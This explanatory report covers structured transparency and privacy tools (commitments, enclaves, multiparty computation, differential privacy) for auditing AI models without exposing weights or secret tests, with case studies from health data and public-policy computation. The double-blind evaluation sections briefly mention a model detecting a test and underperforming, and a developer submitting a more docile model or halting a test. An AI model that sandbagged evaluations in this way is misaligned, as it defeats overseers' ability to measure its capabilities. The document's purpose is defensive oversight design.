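# Structured transparency: overseeing AI development without surveillance

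## What is structured transparency, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that specific parties learn specific facts, for specific uses, and nothing else. The secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the vote count without learning how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly lets a guard learn that a suitcase is safe without seeing what the owner packed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave both examples and built a general framework around them. The paper came from researchers at the University of Oxford, its Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. The name came from the researcher Eric Drexler.

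Their examples were mostly medical records, smart meters and credit scores, but overseeing AI raises the same problem. A current AI model consists of weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Training is the expensive process that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the developer (the company or state body that trains and runs it) guards them closely. An overseer (a regulator, an auditor, a government safety institute or another state) often needs only a few facts about what the model can do.

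Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and has written a set of secret questions to find out. The overseer can send the questions through the developer's API, the online interface that customers use. But then the developer can read every question, and the questions may end up, by design or by accident, in the next round of training data. Or the overseer can ask for the weights and run the test in-house, but then it has to take possession of the developer's whole product to learn one test score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's unprotected weights to keep a test secret.

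In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a contaminated test to an exam whose questions the student has seen beforehand, but they also write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2024 study by Xu and co-authors that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models examined. This shows that leakage is common, but not that developers break confidentiality agreements. The better argument against relying on contracts is that the evaluator cannot check whether the developer kept them.

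Publishing everything would not help either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. For example, a public list of the questions that best expose a model's knowledge of pathogens would itself be a hazard.

### Why one fact brings others with it

Trask and Bluemke's group trace the difficulty to the copy problem and two complications that follow from it. The copy problem is that once someone shares information, the recipient decides what happens to it next. A court may punish misuse later, but no technical limit prevents it. *Structured Transparency*, a 2024 revision of the group's paper, adds that the number of data-sharing relationships to settle grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. If *n* parties all share data with one another, they have *n*(*n* − 1) relationships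 to settle, which is 2 for two organisations and 90 for ten. The revision also says that nobody can solve the copy problem at present. Solving it may be undesirable anyway, because computers work by copying, and software that stops people from copying has to control what they do on their own machines. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* gives the entertainment industry's copy protection as a warning example.

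The bundling problem is that sharing one fact usually means revealing others. A doorman only needs to know that a customer is old enough to enter, but her driver's licence also shows him her name, address and exact date of birth. She could not cut out the date and show him only that, because he needs the rest of the card to verify it. Surveillance video has the same problem on a larger scale. Investigators may only want to know whether a suspect was in a particular place, but to find out, they have to watch everyone who walked past.

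One remedy is a third party who looks at everything and reports only what matters, but then someone has to oversee the third party. This is called the recursive oversight problem. OpenMined gives the example of a student who does research on medical records. To prevent misuse, the supervisor keeps the records on her own computer and watches what the student does with them. Now the supervisor can misuse them, so the university has to watch the supervisor, and somebody has to watch the university. In AI, the third party might be an agency that holds the weights of every leading model, which would make it a better target for thieves than any single developer.

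Trask and colleagues think these barriers are less fundamental than they look. If data never leaves its owner, nobody else has a copy to misuse. A method that computes an answer from the data where it is stored, and releases only the answer, therefore avoids the copy problem without solving it. The recipient can still copy and share the answer, so the protection depends largely on how much the answer reveals about the data.

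### The five components

The framework divides the job into five guarantees, and its authors explain them with a letter.

Input privacy lets people process information they cannot see. An envelope, for example, lets the postal service carry a letter without reading it. In a computation with input privacy, several parties supply data, and whoever performs the computation does not learn the inputs or intermediate values and learns only the outputs intended for them.

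Output privacy stops the recipient from working backwards from the result to the inputs. For a letter, this means leaving out whatever the writer would rather not reveal. An envelope doesn't help, because the recipient opens it. OpenMined's course text *Structured Transparency* gives an example in which a teacher surveys 1,000 students without seeing any single answer, and learns that their average age is 27. He runs the survey again with one student left out, and the average is 26.98. The total has fallen from 27,000 to about 26,953, so the missing student is 47. The teacher has learned her age even though neither survey leaked anyone's input. Ropes & Gray's *ICO issues new guidance on privacy enhancing technologies* reports that the British data protection regulator sorts privacy tools by the same distinction between inputs and outputs.

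Input verification lets the recipient check that the information going in came from the right source or has some stated property, as the signature on a letter does. Output verification lets the recipient check the processing itself. Trask and colleagues compare it to a wax seal, but they concede that the two kinds of verification nearly merge in this example, because carrying a letter involves almost no computation. A clearer example is their tax auditor, who checks whether the money a company paid its employees moved as the tax code requires.

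Flow governance concerns who may change the arrangement. Every party with a stake needs a guarantee that the others cannot quietly alter the rules later. The Open University's teaching page *Structured Transparency* illustrates this with a safe that has one lock for each party, so nobody can change anything until every key is in place. This captures the idea better than the letter analogy, in which the envelope travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

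Privacy and verification usually conflict, because hiding information from a snoop also hides it from an inspector. People checking paper documents by eye have to see what they are checking, so a tax auditor has to read the accounts and a doorman has to see the whole ID card. Getting a more trustworthy answer therefore normally means exposing more information. The framework's main technical claim is that cryptography eases this trade-off by letting a person prove one attribute of a document while keeping the rest hidden. The 2020 paper describes the tools for input verification as the most promising and the least used. Output verification is less mature, and the Open University page describes it as still under development.

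Not every information flow needs all five components. For a scheme that pools household electricity readings, Trask and colleagues judge that input privacy, output privacy and governance are probably enough, since nobody involved has a reason to falsify the data. In AI oversight, verification is the component an overseer most needs, because the overseen party may have strong reasons to cheat. A developer whose product launch depends on a test result has a strong reason to submit a more docile model than the one it sells, and a state hiding a military project has an even stronger reason to deceive an overseer.

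### Where the idea came from, and what it leaves open

The framework takes its view of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that protecting privacy means holding each flow of information to the norms of its own setting. In an example from Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a patient tells a doctor about a rash but not about a salary. The patient wants the doctor to know about the rash, so privacy here does not mean secrecy. According to *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), a statement of such a norm must name the sender, the recipient and the subject of the information, the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared. Here the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the condition is confidentiality. If the doctor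 sells the same facts to an employer, the recipient and the condition change, and the norm is breached.

Critics object that contextual integrity tends to justify whatever people already do, because it is built on existing norms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) makes this objection and cites the philosopher Van de Poel, who calls the theory inherently conservative. The paper adds that the theory handles inferred facts poorly, such as an age that software guesses from a photograph. Output privacy partly addresses this second problem, because it concerns what a recipient can infer.

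Trask and colleagues separate ends (which information flows are right) from means (how to enforce a flow once somebody has chosen it). After a short tribute to Nissenbaum, they mostly discuss means. They call their tools "morally agnostic" and give the example of a company that could learn from people's browsing under perfect encryption, add every statistical safeguard, and then use the results to manipulate those people.

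This gap matters more for AI than for medicine. Doctors and patients have had a long time to settle what each may know, but no comparable custom covers what a safety institute may learn about an unreleased model, let alone what one government may learn about another's data centers. Somebody has to negotiate those terms, and the tools will enforce them whether they are good or bad.

### The basic tools

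A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data in advance without revealing it. To commit to a model's weights, the developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. If the developer later swaps the file, its hash will no longer match the published string. If an outsider could guess the data, such as a yes or a no, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

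Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One common method splits each secret number into random shares. To hide the number 5, its owner might give 582 to Alex and −577 to Bob. If each doubles his share, they hold 1,164 and −1,154, which add up to 10, twice the secret number. Neither can work out the secret number from his own share, but they could recover it by combining their shares. Working systems draw the shares from a fixed range and wrap around at its end, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret number.

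Homomorphic encryption serves a similar purpose, but only one party computes on the data. The owner encrypts the data and another party computes on it without decrypting it. The result is encrypted under the same key, so only the keyholder can read it. This requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Multiparty computation requires less computation but far more communication between the parties.

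A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, relies on hardware instead. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running inside. An outsider who checks that signature relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer put in the chip and on certificates that the manufacturer issues. These form the root of trust, meaning the key, chip, organisation or person that must be trustworthy for all the other guarantees to hold.

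A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The customer at the door could prove that a licensing office had certified her as over 18 without revealing her date of birth. Anonymous credentials, which are digital certificates that prove an attribute of the holder without identifying them, work this way. A developer could also combine a zero-knowledge proof with a commitment to show that the weights matching a published fingerprint have some property.

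Differential privacy protects outputs by adding measured random noise to statistics. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the noisy procedure. The guarantee is that for any set of results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

When ε is about 0.7, *e*^ε is 2, and joining a study at most doubles the chance of anything that might happen to a person because of the published results. Privacy losses add up across releases. OpenMined's course gives a hypothetical example of two hospitals that each release 20 units of ε about the same patient, for a total of 40. Even 20 units would protect the patient very little, since *e*^20 is about 485 million, so the choice of ε matters as much as the method.

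The oldest tool is a trusted human intermediary, such as an inspector or accountant, who sees the confidential material and reports only the agreed finding. An intermediary can notice things that nobody thought to write into a protocol. But relying on one does not solve the recursive oversight problem, and people can be bribed, deceived or replaced.

### One test, five guarantees

Checking the statement "this model scores below a danger threshold on a secret test" requires the model's weights, which belong to the developer, and the test questions, which belong to the overseer. Both sides want to learn a single fact from these inputs, whether the score is below the threshold.

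Input privacy here means that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, which makes the test a double-blind evaluation. The two sides could load the weights and questions into a secure enclave or, in principle, split both into shares and use multiparty computation. The model's answers must also be hidden from the developer, because an answer about growing a pathogen reveals much of the question.

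Even if each run releases only one word, repeated runs can weaken output privacy. On a test of 100 questions, seven yes-or-no results at well-chosen thresholds are enough to reveal the exact score. A developer who may submit many slightly different models can likewise learn what the test rewards. The practical defence is to limit the number of runs and agree in advance on what each one releases. Differential privacy is less useful here. It adds noise to hide one person among thousands, but the overseer wants a fact about one particular model, which the noise would blur.

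Input verification means checking that an evaluation uses the right weights and the right questions. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, sees this as the weak point of current practice. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) observes that when a lab publishes a safety assessment today, no outsider can confirm that the assessed system is the one in use. A commitment to the weights solves part of this problem, because the overseer can record the fingerprint of the tested file. The developer must also show that the model answering the public has the same fingerprint. The overseer should commit to the questions too, because otherwise the developer could suspect that somebody rewrote them after seeing the model's answers.

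Output verification checks that the agreed scoring program ran on those inputs. An attestation from the enclave can show this, and in principle so can a zero-knowledge proof. Neither shows that the test was any good. A verified score will still be misleading if the questions miss the dangerous skill, or if the model performs below its ability because it detects a test.

The remaining issue is flow governance, which concerns who may rerun the test, change the threshold, or publish the result. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, code runs only after both parties have approved it, and the only extra power held by the party renting the enclave is to switch it off. A developer with that power might stop a test to avoid a bad score, so the parties should agree beforehand on how to interpret an interrupted test.

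If all five guarantees hold, the overseer gets a statement such as "the model with fingerprint *X* scored below the threshold on the test with fingerprint *Y*, according to program *Z*." The statement doesn't include the model's weights or the test questions.

### From data privacy to AI governance

Three years later, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the original framework, explicitly extended it to AI. The paper notes that an auditor who wants to study a company's model is in much the same position as a researcher who wants to study a hospital's records without taking them away. It keeps the five components and adds a fourth obstacle, the edit problem, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on without the recipient being able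 to tell. For example, a hospital that buys an audited model would want to know that nobody has modified it since the audit. The 2024 revision of the original framework also includes this problem.

Bluemke and colleagues also propose uses well beyond testing. A public registry of audited models could let an app builder confirm cryptographically that the model answering children's questions is the one auditors approved for that purpose. The owner of a therapy app could check that its model follows quality guidelines without reading anyone's conversations. Companies could pool accident reports from anonymous sources who can prove where they work. Here they had in mind the many screenshots of odd behaviour by Microsoft's Bing Chat that people had recently posted on Twitter. Some were faked, and readers could not tell which. Several parties might also govern one model jointly. Private regulators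 might compete to certify models under public supervision, an idea they take from Clark and Hadfield.

The 2023 paper overstates what API access achieves when it says this solves the copy and bundling problems. API access does solve them for the model's weights, because researchers can study the model without receiving the weights. But the developer still receives the researchers' questions in plain text, so if the test is secret, the researchers face the copy problem instead of the developer.

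Bluemke and colleagues also worry that auditing software from rival companies may not work together, and that a single firm could come to own the infrastructure of AI governance. They recommend adopting open protocols, like those of the internet, before practices become entrenched. Most of the uses they describe were still proposals when they wrote. The closest to a working example was a project by Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand, which planned to let outside researchers audit the two companies' recommendation algorithms with OpenMined's software.

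## How do researchers already study confidential data they cannot take away?

Researchers have long studied tax returns, census forms and hospital records without taking copies home. Today they usually do this in a trusted research environment, also known as a secure data environment. The data stay on a system that their holder controls, approved researchers log in to work on them, and someone checks the results before they leave the system. These environments rely mostly on rules and people for protection and use very little cryptography. Keeping the data there avoids the copy problem as long as nobody can get a file of records out. But in many of these environments researchers can still read individual records on the screen, so input privacy is only partial.

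### The Five Safes

The designers of these environments usually work from a framework called the Five Safes. UK Biobank (2026), a charity that supplies health data to researchers, traces it to a "four safes" model that the UK Office for National Statistics published in 2003. The office soon used it to structure training courses for researchers (LIMSWiki, *Five Safes*). Statistics New Zealand, the earliest adopter, gave the framework its current name, according to *Using the Five Safes*. In *Five Safes*, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016) present the framework as a tool for designing and evaluating access systems. They think a good design has legal, technical, statistical and, above all, human parts.

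The *Five Safes* website phrases the framework's five dimensions as questions. Suppose a researcher wants to use health records to find out whether a diabetes drug causes heart attacks.

- **Safe projects:** Is this study a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the records?
- **Safe people:** Can this researcher be trusted with them? Training helps, and so does an employer who would suffer for any misuse.
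- **Safe settings:** Does the place of work prevent misuse? It might be a locked room, or a remote desktop with no internet connection.
- **Safe data:** How much do the records themselves give away? The holder can remove names, and can replace exact ages with age bands if the study doesn't need them.
- **Safe outputs:** Could the published results reveal anything about a particular patient?

A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. Very detailed records may be acceptable in a locked room, but a file on a public website must be harmless no matter who downloads it.

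### Checking what leaves

Output checking means reviewing results before release to make sure they don't reveal the confidential data behind them. A common rule bars any table cell that counts very few people. Suppose a table of depression diagnoses by village and age shows one patient over 90 in a village where only one person is that old. The neighbours would learn that person's diagnosis. A checker who required at least ten people per cell would remove that cell before the table was released.

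Blanking one cell may not be enough. If a table gives 30 cases for one village, 17 for another, a blank for a third and a total of 50, anyone can work out that the blank is 3, so the checker has to remove a second number. A minimum count also doesn't protect groups whose members are all alike. If all 12 men in a workplace have the same diagnosis, the cell is large enough to pass but still reveals each man's diagnosis.

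Differencing, which gave away the missing student's age in the teacher's two surveys, is harder to catch because each table looks harmless by itself. Suppose two papers about the same clinic each publish one row of these invented figures:

| Age group | Patients | With the diagnosis | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 65 | 60 | 14 | 46 |
| 40 to 64 | 59 | 13 | 46 |

Every number meets a minimum of ten, but subtracting the lower row from the upper one leaves a single patient, aged 65, who has the diagnosis. Anyone who can identify that patient learns the diagnosis.

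Rounding every count to the nearest five would help here, since both rows would then show 60, 15 and 45. But counts of 13 and 12 would round to 15 and 10, and a reader who knew that the groups differed by one person could again infer the diagnosis. To rule out differencing, a checker would have to compare each new table with all the earlier ones. For 200 tables that means 19,900 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more, or tables that somebody else released from the same records.

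### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England's National Health Service, keeps researchers further from the data. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford built it with the NHS during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers write their analysis code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit it. The Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026) explains that the platform runs the code on the real records, inside the data centres of the companies that already store them, and returns only tables and graphs. *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025) adds that researchers must pass a course before they can enter the secure system to view results. A GP practice with legitimate concerns can switch off access to its records.

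OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of all activity on real patient data, with links to every piece of analysis code. A researcher who tried to look up a neighbour would leave a public record of the attempt. Readers of the log can see what each recorded job did, but they have to trust the operators to record every job. The platform also removes names and addresses, though OpenSAFELY does not rely on this as a sufficient safeguard. Someone who knows when a woman gave birth and when she broke her arm may be able to pick out her record without a name.

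The OpenSAFELY platform had access to 58 million full GP records in 2024, roughly the population of England, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). OpenSAFELY reports that by spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs, and the NHS had formally adopted it as the national data platform for GP records. For its first years, researchers could use it only to study Covid-19. Applications for other studies opened in February 2026, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). By July, researchers had used it for the first large-scale analysis of Pharmacy First consultations, in which pharmacists treat seven common conditions without a GP.

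Its future is less certain than these figures suggest. The wider service is a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*. In January 2026 research access to the records held by Optum, one of the two main suppliers, was closed while Optum and NHS England negotiated over funding. The technical design evidently works at national scale, but the service still depends on continued funding.

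### What does "safe" mean?

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, object that the Five Safes use the word "safe" without any objective standard for measuring safety. Differential privacy gives a number, ε, that people can argue about, whereas an organisation can call its outputs "safe" without committing itself to anything comparable. They also say that the framework assesses risk at a single moment, although risk changes over the life of the data, and that it encourages box-ticking without favouring strong technical measures such as cryptography. They add that it is disconnected from privacy law and serves governments that want to make more use of citizens' data.

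The framework's defenders see it as a way to organise decisions, not to certify that something is safe. Ritchie and Tava, in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, argue that the hardest question is whether a project's benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, and that many of the costs and benefits are "unmeasurable". They would therefore put safe projects ahead of the other four "safes".

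This answer seems right for projects, since no formula can determine how much privacy a cancer study is worth. It is much weaker for settings and outputs, where some of the important facts are easy to test, such as whether a file of individual patient records can leave the system.

### The UK Biobank leak

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. It said it followed the Five Safes, but for most of its history it let approved researchers download the data under a contract that required them to delete it later. From 2024 nearly all new projects had to use its online platform, which blocked downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether files labelled as results contained individual records. For the "safe outputs" part of the Five Safes, UK Biobank listed its review of researchers' publications,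 which happens long after researchers have downloaded their files.

In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential warned in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank was running its platform "seemingly without output checking". On 14 April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 participants. The hospital researchers responsible for two of the projects said that an unregistered person, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's account to get access. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified the data before exporting them.

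The files contained no names or addresses, Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But its account depends heavily on what the hospitals told it, which its investigators had little opportunity to verify independently. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all the listings, and an independent expert concluded that without the tip-off the charity might never have learned of them.

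Cost helps explain the missing check. UK Biobank estimates that manual checking at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it was already buying an automated system when the leak was discovered. Even a perfect system would not affect copies already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs.

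The charity closed the platform in April. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), the chief executive's notice to researchers, set out a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, then limited manual checks, and automated checks by early 2027. The return was delayed, and on 22 October Collins wrote that an outside security firm had cleared the platform but government approval was still pending, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A staged reopening was under way by early December, judging by the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a briefing for local users.

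The leak supports Culnane and colleagues' important point that an organisation could claim all five safes while lacking an effective check on what left its system. It is poor evidence against environments that have such a check, which the framework calls for. The British government evidently still thinks the framework is sound. Its July 2026 guidance on human genomic data focuses on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws a lesson closer to the critics' view, that vetting people before access is not enough and oversight must continue afterwards.

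Output checkers also face a newer risk from AI models. If a researcher trains a model on participants' records and takes the model away, somebody may be able to prompt it into reproducing those records. Rules about small cells don't address this risk, because a trained model has no table cells. UK Biobank's committee wants the risk reviewed urgently.

### When the data holder would rather not share

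Hospitals and statistics offices generally want research on their data to succeed. Social media companies have less reason to, especially when the research concerns harm they may have caused. The European Union's Digital Services Act still gives researchers a right to access their data. Under Article 40, researchers can request publicly visible data directly from the platform, but only vetted researchers may request internal data.

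A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets researchers who want access to a company's internal data, so the company does not choose who examines it. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that applicants must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, and that they get only what is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks. The coordinator also determines the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, so the company does not set the terms alone.

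Platforms can still slow the process down. They may ask for a request to be amended and then seek mediation, and Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* calculates that the whole process can take up to 175 working days, or nearly nine months. The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access. Because the process can take nearly nine months, the lack of access after seven does not prove obstruction. The record on public data is more worrying. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes how researchers met stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year of that scheme.

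### What carries over to auditing AI

Much of this would work for an AI audit. An overseer could approve the project, vet the auditors and give them a controlled room where they can examine a model and the developer's internal records. Auditors could write their tests against a small stand-in model, as OpenSAFELY's users do with dummy data, then submit the code to run on the real model.

Checking outputs may even be easier in an AI audit than at UK Biobank, which has to screen files for tens of thousands of researchers, because an audit might release only a few pages of findings. A strict cap on outgoing data would also stop anyone from taking the full weights of a leading model, since they take up far more space than any report. But an auditor could still leak a valuable training method in a paragraph, so somebody has to read what leaves.

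The main difference is whom the safeguards are meant to restrain. The Five Safes are designed for an honest data holder and a researcher who might misuse the data. A statistics office has no obvious reason to give a researcher a fake census, but an AI developer might submit a safer model than the one it sells, withhold embarrassing files, or block an awkward finding by calling it a trade secret. None of the five questions covers whether the data are genuine. Checking that requires input verification, which enclave-based tests are meant to provide by proving which model ran. Secure multiparty computation can remove the need for a single data holder, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone's inputs are true.

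The developer should therefore not have sole control over the setting and the output check. The Digital Services Act suggests one remedy, letting a regulator set the terms. For outputs, the parties could agree in advance on a short list of things the developer may remove, such as training methods, and let a neutral reviewer settle disputes. This would protect the developer's secrets without letting it veto the conclusions.

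OpenSAFELY's public log also needs changing. Everyone benefits when the code of a health study is published, but publishing a secret test's code would reveal the questions. The auditor could instead publish a commitment to the test code before the run and show the code only to a small group of reviewers. Outsiders could still use the log to count the tests and notice if a result never appeared, as long as someone other than the developer kept the log.

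## Has secure multiparty computation worked in public policy?

A trusted research environment needs somebody to hold all the data. Sometimes no acceptable holder exists, because the data owners are rivals or because the law keeps two agencies from combining their files. Secure multiparty computation lets the owners compute a joint result without one. Since 2008 it has produced usable results in a farm auction, a series of wage surveys, a study of tax records and a pandemic app. But the calculations were fairly simple, and much of the effort went into legal approval, spreadsheets and explaining the method to nervous participants.

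### How to add numbers without seeing them

Suppose three employers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, want to know their combined payroll, but none will show its own figure to anyone. Ash pays $120 million a year, Birch $75 million and Cedar $240 million. They agree to count in a circle from 0 to 999, so 999 plus 1 is 0.

Ash picks two random numbers, 613 and 842, then calculates the third number that brings the sum to 120 on the circle. That number is 665, because 613 + 842 + 665 = 2,120, and dropping the thousands leaves 120. Ash sends each of these three shares to a different server. Birch and Cedar do the same with their own figures.

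| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Payroll (no server sees this) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 613 | 842 | 665 | 120 |
| Birch | 207 | 391 | 477 | 75 |
| Cedar | 958 | 114 | 168 | 240 |
| Sum on the circle | 778 | 347 | 310 | 435 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,435, which is 435 on the circle, so the combined payroll is 435. This method is called additive secret sharing. Server 1 holds one of Ash's shares, 613, but that share is equally compatible with every payroll from 0 to 999. Combining it with Server 2's share reveals nothing more about Ash's payroll, because the third share is still missing.

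An average requires two such sums, one for pay and one for headcount, and a wage gap between two groups requires four. Other operations require more communication. The servers generally have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and many more to find out which is larger.

The secrecy depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so separate organisations should run them. The servers also have to do the arithmetic correctly. If Server 2 published 397 instead of 347, the total would come out as 485 and nobody would notice. Cryptographers call a server semi-honest if it follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. Some protocols catch servers that deviate from the protocol, but they are slower.

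The employers also have to enter true figures. Some protocols can reject a hidden number outside an agreed range, but they can't detect a false one within it. The group also has to be large enough that the total doesn't reveal any one employer's figure, and three employers are too few. Ash can subtract its own 120 from 435 and learn that its two rivals together pay 315. If Birch then tells Ash its figure, Ash can work out Cedar's. Output checking is therefore as necessary here as in a data room.

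### A sugar beet market and a wage survey

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues) describes the first large practical use, an auction for Danish sugar beet farmers in January 2008. The farmers sold their beets to a single processor, Danisco, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, those contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow beets most profitably. In the auction, each farmer would state how much he wanted to buy or sell at each possible price, and an auctioneer would find the price at which supply met demand.

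There was no suitable auctioneer. A bid reveals something about a farmer's finances, and Danisco could have used that knowledge when it renegotiated contracts. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without it, partly because some contracts secured debts that farmers owed it. Even anonymous bids would have shown Danisco how much farmers were willing to trade at other prices, which is valuable to a monopolist.

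So Danisco, the growers' association and the research project each ran one server. Any two of them could have reconstructed the bids together, so the scheme tolerated less collusion than the one in the payroll example. To search the 4,000 possible prices, the servers added up supply and demand at each price, compared the two at the middle price, discarded half the range and repeated. About 12 comparisons were enough, because halving 4,000 prices 12 times leaves only one. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, reports that the whole computation took about 30 minutes. In all, 1,229 farmers took part, and they traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. According to Partisia, a company that one of the researchers co-founded, the auction ran every year until 2015, when the industry no longer needed it.

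The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city's mayor and local employers to close pay gaps, had a similar problem when employers that had pledged to contribute payroll data began to worry about the legal and commercial risks. Boston University offered multiparty computation as a solution. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent party. That party sends the university only the sum of all the companies' random numbers, which the university subtracts from the combined disguised totals. The method is the same as in the payroll example, but with two servers instead of three.

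The council has published results every two years or so since 2016. The latest round, in 2025, covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of the area's employees, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Women earned 12 cents less for each dollar men earned, down from 21 cents in 2023, while the racial gap widened from 27 cents to 31. Employers take part voluntarily, so some of the change may reflect which ones joined. The data showed that men's pay had fallen, but not why.

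Massachusetts has since extended the approach statewide. A 2024 law requires larger employers to submit workforce data. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) analyses 1,526 forms from private and non-profit employers, covering about 760,000 people. The team also applied differential privacy, with ε of about 1.19, so each published count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the figure in the data.

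However, the state version protects employers less than the Boston one. Employers submitted their forms as PDF files, some handwritten, and the team extracted the numbers with text-recognition software, then corrected large errors by hand. The people preparing the data could therefore read the forms before the multiparty computation began. At that stage, a locked room and computers that never connected to the internet protected the forms. The report also cannot yet measure the private-sector wage gap, because the federal form that employers reuse no longer includes pay data.

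### Tax records in Estonia

Of the students who began computing degrees in Estonia between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that technology companies were hiring them away. Checking this required linking the education ministry's records with the tax board's, but tax secrecy rules were an obstacle. The tax board normally released incomes only for groups of at least three people who shared the same characteristics, which excluded anyone with an unusual combination.

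*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how economists did the study with multiparty computation instead. The two agencies split their own data, 623,361 education records and about 10.5 million tax records, into shares before uploading them. The three servers belonged to the state's Information System Authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica, which makes the software, Sharemind. The economists sent commands to the servers and got back only aggregate results.

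The results contradicted the universities' theory. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) reports that in most years, computing undergraduates were less likely to have jobs than undergraduates in other subjects. For comparison, the economists also ran the study the traditional way, which was less private and less accurate than the encrypted version. Dropping people with unusual records removed 10% to 30% of the sample and shifted the estimates of student employment by 4% to 13%.

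It was also slow and awkward. Preparing the data took 384 hours of computing. The economists' internet connection kept dropping, which forced about 25 restarts, and each could take a working day because three organisations had to act. One script counted a person's whole income as zero if a single entry was missing, so most students seemed to earn nothing. Rerunning the work took six days, but the analyst had used the old script again, and the team lost another eight days. A separate mix-up over students' study status produced plausible graphs, and the team found it too late for the economists to redo every chart before the servers went offline as agreed. With an ordinary dataset, somebody might have spotted these errors by looking at a few rows.

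The economists' institute used Sharemind again to compare the employment of former pupils with special needs from general schools and from special schools, as Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* describes.

### Counts from phones

The largest of these systems by volume collected statistics from Covid-19 exposure notification, the Apple and Google system that warned people when their phones had been near an infected person's. Health authorities wanted to know how many warnings appeared without learning who got one. If a phone's owner opted in, the software split each figure into two shares and encrypted one for the ISRG, the non-profit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, and the other for the US National Institutes of Health. Each organisation added up its shares, and a third, MITRE, combined the two sums.

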